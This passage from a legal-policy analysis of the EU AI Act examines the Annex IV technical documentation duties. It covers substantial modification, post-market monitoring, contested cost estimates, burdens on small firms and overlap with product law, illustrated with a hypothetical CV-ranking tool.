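A change is a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the Section 2 requirements or alters the intended purpose. Recital 128 sets a lower threshold, a change that "may affect" compliance, and gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. Recitals are not legally binding, but a cautious provider would test a change before deciding that it is harmless.

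A rival trains its own scoring model and retrains it every three months on recruiters' latest decisions. Article 43(4) exempts systems that continue to learn after sale from reassessment if the changes were part of the original assessment and appear under point 2(f). The recital describes such systems as "automatically adapting", which doesn't quite fit a model that engineers retrain by hand. But the rival may not need this exemption, because the definition of substantial modification already excludes changes the provider planned and assessed.

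The plan has to set specific limits, so "We will retrain the model regularly" is not enough. The rival should specify which data it will use, which parts of the tool will stay fixed, which tests each new version must pass, and when it will go back to the old one. Suppose a new version gets 1,840 of the 2,000 test applicants right (92%), but only 140 of the 200 older applicants (70%). A plan that requires only stable overall accuracy would let this version through. Recruiters also mostly invite people whom the tool ranked highly, so each new model learns partly from the old one's rankings. Article 15 requires providers of such systems to address this feedback problem.

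A supplier might update the model behind the ranking tool without telling anyone, causing the tool to score the same CVs differently. Point 6 covers only changes "made by the provider", and the supplier is not the provider of the tool. But the definition of substantial modification does not depend on who makes the change. On a literal reading, the update could fall outside point 6 and still require a new conformity assessment.

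The firm cannot solve this by writing under point 2(f) that the supplier may update the model, because that doesn't describe the change or its effect on performance. The firm would do better to fix the model version by contract, require notice of updates in the written agreement under Article 25(4), and run the 2,000 CVs through each new version before switching. A small daily test would catch unannounced updates. The firm has a good case for recording the change and carrying on if the results stay within the limits it set in advance, but not if accuracy for older applicants drops to 60%.

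Fixing the version only postpones a change of model, because suppliers eventually retire old ones. The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, which could specify how much testing is enough. Schnurr argues in *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* that clearer rules would reduce legal uncertainty. The question is a practical one for this industry, as one of the cases in CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) is a tool for evaluating job candidates.

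### Point 9: watching the tool in use

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, and to check whether the system still complies. Point 9 requires the documentation to describe how the provider does this and to include the post-market monitoring plan.

In its plan, the firm might say that every quarter it will compare the shares of older and younger applicants who rank in the top ten, and investigate if the gap grows by more than five percentage points. The plan should also name the person responsible and explain where the data will come from, which is difficult because employers hold much of it and may not want to share it. Relying on customer complaints would be worse, because a recruiter has no reason to complain about a good applicant she never noticed.

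The original Article 72(3) required the Commission to set a binding template for the post-market monitoring plan. The Digital Omnibus replaced this with guidance that includes a template, which the recitals describe as voluntary. The stated aim is to let providers fit monitoring to their own organisation. The plan is still compulsory. The guidance is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the duty to prepare technical documentation starts to apply to the ranking tool. A firm that waits for the guidance will have little time to negotiate data access with its customers.

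### Does Article 72 already apply?

The Digital Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of their providers. Article 72 is in a different chapter, and the postponement does not mention it. Article 72 therefore appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, even though the rules that make a system high-risk do not yet apply.

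Published accounts differ. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* treats monitoring and the reporting of serious incidents under Article 73 as in force since that date, at least for AI in regulated products. The law firm Pinsent Masons appeared to take the opposite view when lawmakers reached their deal in May 2026, counting monitoring and incident reporting among the high-risk rules facing delay. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the general date and lists the postponed sections, but doesn't say whether Article 72 was postponed. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* gave August 2026 as the start date for Article 73, but it was published in September 2025, before the postponement.

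On the literal reading, the firm would oddly have to monitor compliance with requirements that do not yet bind it, under a plan that belongs in a file it does not yet have to write. Article 111(2) is also evidence against this reading, because its exemption for systems already on the market currently covers every ranking tool on sale.

The firm therefore probably has no enforceable monitoring duty yet, although this isn't explicit in the amendment or its recitals. It would still benefit from collecting data now. Without figures from before December 2027, it will find it hard to tell whether any lower rankings it later finds for older applicants came from a model update or were there all along.

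## Does the documentation cost too much?

Critics of Annex IV say that its documentation costs too much per system, burdens small firms most, and repeats work that product law already requires. They also say that providers can't tell how much detail to give. The main cost estimates date from 2021, before the Act was final, and much of the newer evidence comes from interviews with companies that were still preparing for the rules.

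### What the file costs to write

The European Commission paid for a cost study led by CEPS, a Brussels think tank. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, listed the tasks that each planned requirement would create and took a standard time for each task from tables that the German government uses. They multiplied the hours by €32, the average hourly wage in the EU's information and communication sector, and added the cost of extra staff and outside services. These are their results for a system that costs €170,000 to develop:

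| Requirement | Estimated yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Provision of information | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

Documentation costs €4,390, which is 15% of the total and would add less than 3% to the cost of developing the system. This pays for about 37 hours of work and a twentieth of a data officer's time. Only about 18 of those hours are spent describing how the provider built the system and how it works. Most of the rest are spent protecting confidential information and answering requests from authorities.

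Eighteen hours looks far too low for Annex IV. If the firm with the ranking tool answered all 488 questions that Punzi and colleagues wrote for recruitment tools, it would have just over two minutes for each. The comparison is a little unfair, because many of those questions concern work that appears in other rows of the table. Renda and colleagues estimated the cost of the requirements in a 2020 Commission White Paper, not Annex IV. They counted some items that are now in Annex IV, such as what the system optimises for, under the provision of information.

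Stakeholders also said that €32 an hour was too low, at least in richer countries. Adding the whole information row to the documentation row and doubling the total would give about €16,000, or 9% of the development cost. That is a noticeable expense, but it would rarely decide whether a company builds a product. The estimate also leaves out the cost of outside lawyers and consultants, which is the bigger gap.

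### The €31 billion estimate

A much higher estimate soon made headlines. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* put the yearly cost to European businesses at €10.9 billion by 2025 and predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20%. Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, part of a pro-industry US think tank.

In *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), CEPS replied that Mueller had misread its study. The €29,277 total is about 17% of the €170,000 development cost, and he had apparently applied that 17% to all investment in AI. But the main requirements cover only high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10% of AI systems. The full 17% also applies only to a company that does none of the required work already.

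Mueller told Tech Monitor that the 10% was arbitrary and that up to 35% of the European economy was exposed. The 10% is indeed an assumption, but his 35% is worse because it counts whole sectors, while the Act lists particular uses. For example, a chatbot that tells customers a bank's opening hours is not high-risk just because it belongs to a bank. Renda and colleagues put the cost for the AI industry worldwide at €1.6 billion to €3.3 billion in 2025. Even if twice as many systems were high-risk, the cost would be well below Mueller's cost estimate for Europe alone.

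In *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, Haataja and Bryson also critiqued the Commission's cost analysis and listed topics that it needed to explain further.

Mueller also warned that a small or medium-sized company could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system. CEPS suspected that he had added its estimate of €330,000 for setting up a quality management system from scratch to its estimate of €71,400 a year for maintaining one. If so, hardly any of the €400,000 is for technical documentation.

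The Commission told Tech Monitor that such a bill would be "truly exceptional", because most of the companies affected already had a quality management system under product safety law. That reason doesn't apply to the firm with the ranking tool, because product safety law doesn't cover software that ranks CVs. The firm may well have to build a quality management system from scratch. Even the lowest set-up estimate, €193,000, is more than 40 times the estimate for documentation. It would be nearly 4% of a year's sales for a firm with a turnover of €5 million.

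The Act originally let only microenterprises set up their quality management system in a simplified way, but the 2026 amendment extended this option to all SMEs.

### What a careful developer would do anyway

Much of the expense comes from the work that the file records. Writing up the results of the test on 2,000 past applicants might take a day, but if two recruiters each spent three minutes judging each CV, they would need 200 hours between them. At €32 an hour, that comes to €6,400, which is more than the whole documentation estimate.

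The firm would probably run a test like this without the Act, since it can hardly sell a ranking tool without knowing whether it works. It has less commercial reason to break the results down by age, because its customers may never ask. The breakdown costs little once the test exists. The main expense is addressing the problem when the firm finds that accuracy for older applicants is only 75%.

Renda and colleagues tried to allow for work that companies already do. They expected this, together with savings from experience, to reduce the cost by about 36% by 2025, to roughly €18,700. One company in the same business as our hypothetical firm supports the idea that some of the work is already being done. Maria Zerhusen, head of research at the HR technology company Empion, said in a 2025 interview that documentation had always been part of what Empion considered excellent engineering practice.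 However, her description of her own company is only weak evidence of what its competitors do.

Mueller objected to this argument by asking why the law is needed if companies do the work anyway. The Commission answered that protecting people's rights and safety could not depend on the goodwill of companies. The Commission's answer is more convincing. A documentation duty costs a careful company little beyond putting its existing notes in order, but it costs a careless one a great deal because it first has to do the testing. An average discount of 36% does not show that difference.

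### Small firms and the simplified form

The interview with Empion comes from *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025). The researchers held 15 interviews with companies and civil society organisations in September and October 2025, then a workshop with 15 participants. Interviewees consistently named documentation as one of the most burdensome parts of the Act.

A representative of Jungheinrich, a large maker of forklift trucks, objected above all to keeping "20 or 50 required documents" up to date. Julia Hoxha, who runs the health technology company Zana, said a start-up with a high-risk product had to hire a regulatory officer from day one, alongside its chief technology officer. A small legal technology company said it needed expert opinions and that its customers were already asking about compliance.

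The cost of technical documentation would hurt small firms more, because a firm with ten customers has to spread it over ten contracts, while a large competitor spreads it over thousands.

The interviews cannot show how large the problem is, because the researchers chose participants for their variety, and 15 conversations give no reliable average in euros or hours. The German AI Association, an industry body, supported the study, and Kilian sits on its board and runs a company that tests AI systems. The complaints may still be true, but a survey of what companies spent would be much stronger evidence.

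The Act's main concession to small providers is a simplified form. Article 11(1) lets SMEs (broadly, companies with fewer than 250 staff) provide the Annex IV information "in a simplified manner", and in July 2026 the European Union extended this option to small mid-caps (broadly, those with fewer than 750). A company that takes this option must use the Commission's form rather than its own short version, and notified bodies must accept the form.

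The form can shorten the answers, but it does not remove any item from Annex IV. The firm would still have to explain why its metrics suit a ranking tool and state how accurate the tool is for people over 50. The rule that notified bodies must accept the form does not help the firm, because its tool does not need a notified body. A market surveillance authority could hardly object to the Commission's form, but it could still find the answers not detailed enough to show compliance.

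The amended article also sets no deadline for the form, and a small firm can use the simplified documentation only once the form exists. If the form is late, many firms will already have written the full version.

Software may help more than the form does. Sovrano, Hine and colleagues (2025) explored in *Simplifying software compliance* how ChatGPT and DoXpert, a specialised compliance tool, could help developers draft this documentation. They saw a risk of high costs for small companies because few people know both the law and the technology well. An AI model can turn an engineer's notes into a readable description in minutes, but someone still has to run the tests. A firm that lets the model invent results risks a fine for misleading the authorities.

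### How much detail is enough?

Annex IV requires a "detailed description" of several things without defining "detailed". In 2024, Golpayegani and colleagues found that the annex stated most of its elements only at a high level. They proposed AI Cards, a common format for this information that both people and software can read. With it, an authority could search the documentation of hundreds of hiring tools for missing entries, but a person would still have to judge whether the reasons a provider gives are sound.

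The vagueness costs money, because a provider that does not know what will satisfy an inspector may write more than it needs to or pay a lawyer to tell it how much is enough. Renda and colleagues left legal fees out of their estimate, partly because the fees depend on how complex and strict the rules turn out to be, so the estimate omits a cost that unclear rules would raise. Doreen Soeder, head of compliance at the medical software company Tiplu, told Hacker and colleagues that her company did not know how anyone would eventually audit it.

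Still, there is a good case for flexible wording, because the same nine points have to cover an insulin pump, a ranking tool built on someone else's model and a program made of handwritten rules. If Annex IV had demanded only an accuracy percentage, the firm could have entered 90% and never mentioned that recruiters read only the top of the list. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that AI is hard to standardise because its behaviour is partly random, it depends on data, and methods for evaluating it are immature. A very precise list from 2024 would probably have become outdated.

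But flexible wording only works if the detail appears elsewhere, and the standards and guidance meant to provide it are late. In the amending regulation's recitals, lawmakers blame the delayed standards, along with slow preparations by national authorities, for a compliance burden "heavier than expected".

Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 organisations, including the AI companies Mistral and Helsing, for *European AI Standards*. They warned that companies needed at least 12 months to put the standards into practice and would get only about six. The OECD's *Making digital regulation work*, which presents the same study, gives 6 to 12 months as a realistic time for a single standard.

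Almost all the standards were still unfinished in October 2026, so the postponement to December 2027 may not give providers enough time. Providers of hiring tools asked for 12 months with each standard before the deadline, which they would get only for standards published by the start of December 2026.

Some civil society groups have little sympathy for companies. Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights organisation, told Hacker and colleagues that companies had contributed to the delays and that he found it somewhat hypocritical of them to cite those delays as a reason to reopen the law. He may be right about some companies, but a 40-person firm that never sat on a standards committee is hardly to blame for the delays.

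### Overlap with product law

An insulin pump that uses AI to set doses must comply with both the AI Act and the EU's Medical Device Regulation. Article 11(2) of the AI Act requires its maker to draw up a single file for both laws. The maker doesn't have to describe the same pump twice, but the file must still contain all the information each law requires.

Soeder said that the medical device rules already implied much of what the AI Act now spells out, such as checks on data quality. She wanted Tiplu's notified body to add the AI requirements to its existing checklist. The amended Article 43(3) comes close to that. The AI requirements become part of the normal product assessment, and a notified body for medical devices may check them along with the medical device rules if it meets certain conditions. The body must also apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

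Banks have a similar complaint. The online bank N26 told Hacker and colleagues that it estimated a "more or less" 90% overlap between the conformity assessment and part of the German rules on risk management in banks. Article 11(2) does not help banks, because banking rules are not product safety law. Article 18 lets them keep the technical documentation with the records they hold under EU financial law, so they don't need a separate archive, but they still have to write the documentation.

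Under the new Article 2(13), the 2026 amendment also lets the Commission limit particular duties for a high-risk regulated product where product law already protects people at least as well. These include the duties in Article 11, so some manufacturers may eventually write less than Annex IV now requires. The Commission must specify the systems and duties concerned by 2 August 2027, a year before the rules apply to regulated products. These limits cannot apply to the ranking tool, which is high-risk because of its use.

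The amendment removes AI in machines, such as a factory robot's system for detecting people, from the Act's direct high-risk rules. The Commission must write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the relevant Section 2 requirements, which include technical documentation, but the amendment does not require machine makers to follow Annex IV point by point. The Commission could keep nearly all of the list or shorten it considerably.

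This matters most after an accident. Suppose the robot fails to detect a worker in dark clothing and injures him. Investigators will want to know whether the maker tested the system on dark clothing, what it found and who decided the result was acceptable. If the maker wasn't required to write this down, they may have to rely on what its engineers remember. The Act's condition that protection must not fall therefore depends on how well the Commission compares the two sets of rules.

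Civil society groups told Hacker and colleagues that simplification must not erode rights. Unlike the companies, they complained that the public gets to see too little of the documentation.

### What the amendment is supposed to save

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) gives initial estimates of €297.2 million to €433.2 million in savings. These estimates cover the whole package, from registration to supervision, and don't separate out the savings from simpler documentation.

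The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment for the proposal, arguing that the changes were technical and left no real alternatives to compare. Its calculations, in an accompanying staff paper, often build on the impact assessment for the original Act, so the estimated savings may carry over some of the uncertainty in the 2021 forecasts.

The estimate is also based on the Commission's proposal, which differs from the text that became law. The Commission had proposed to abolish the registration of systems that providers consider exempt from the high-risk rules, but lawmakers only shortened the registration entry. They also added the change for machinery.
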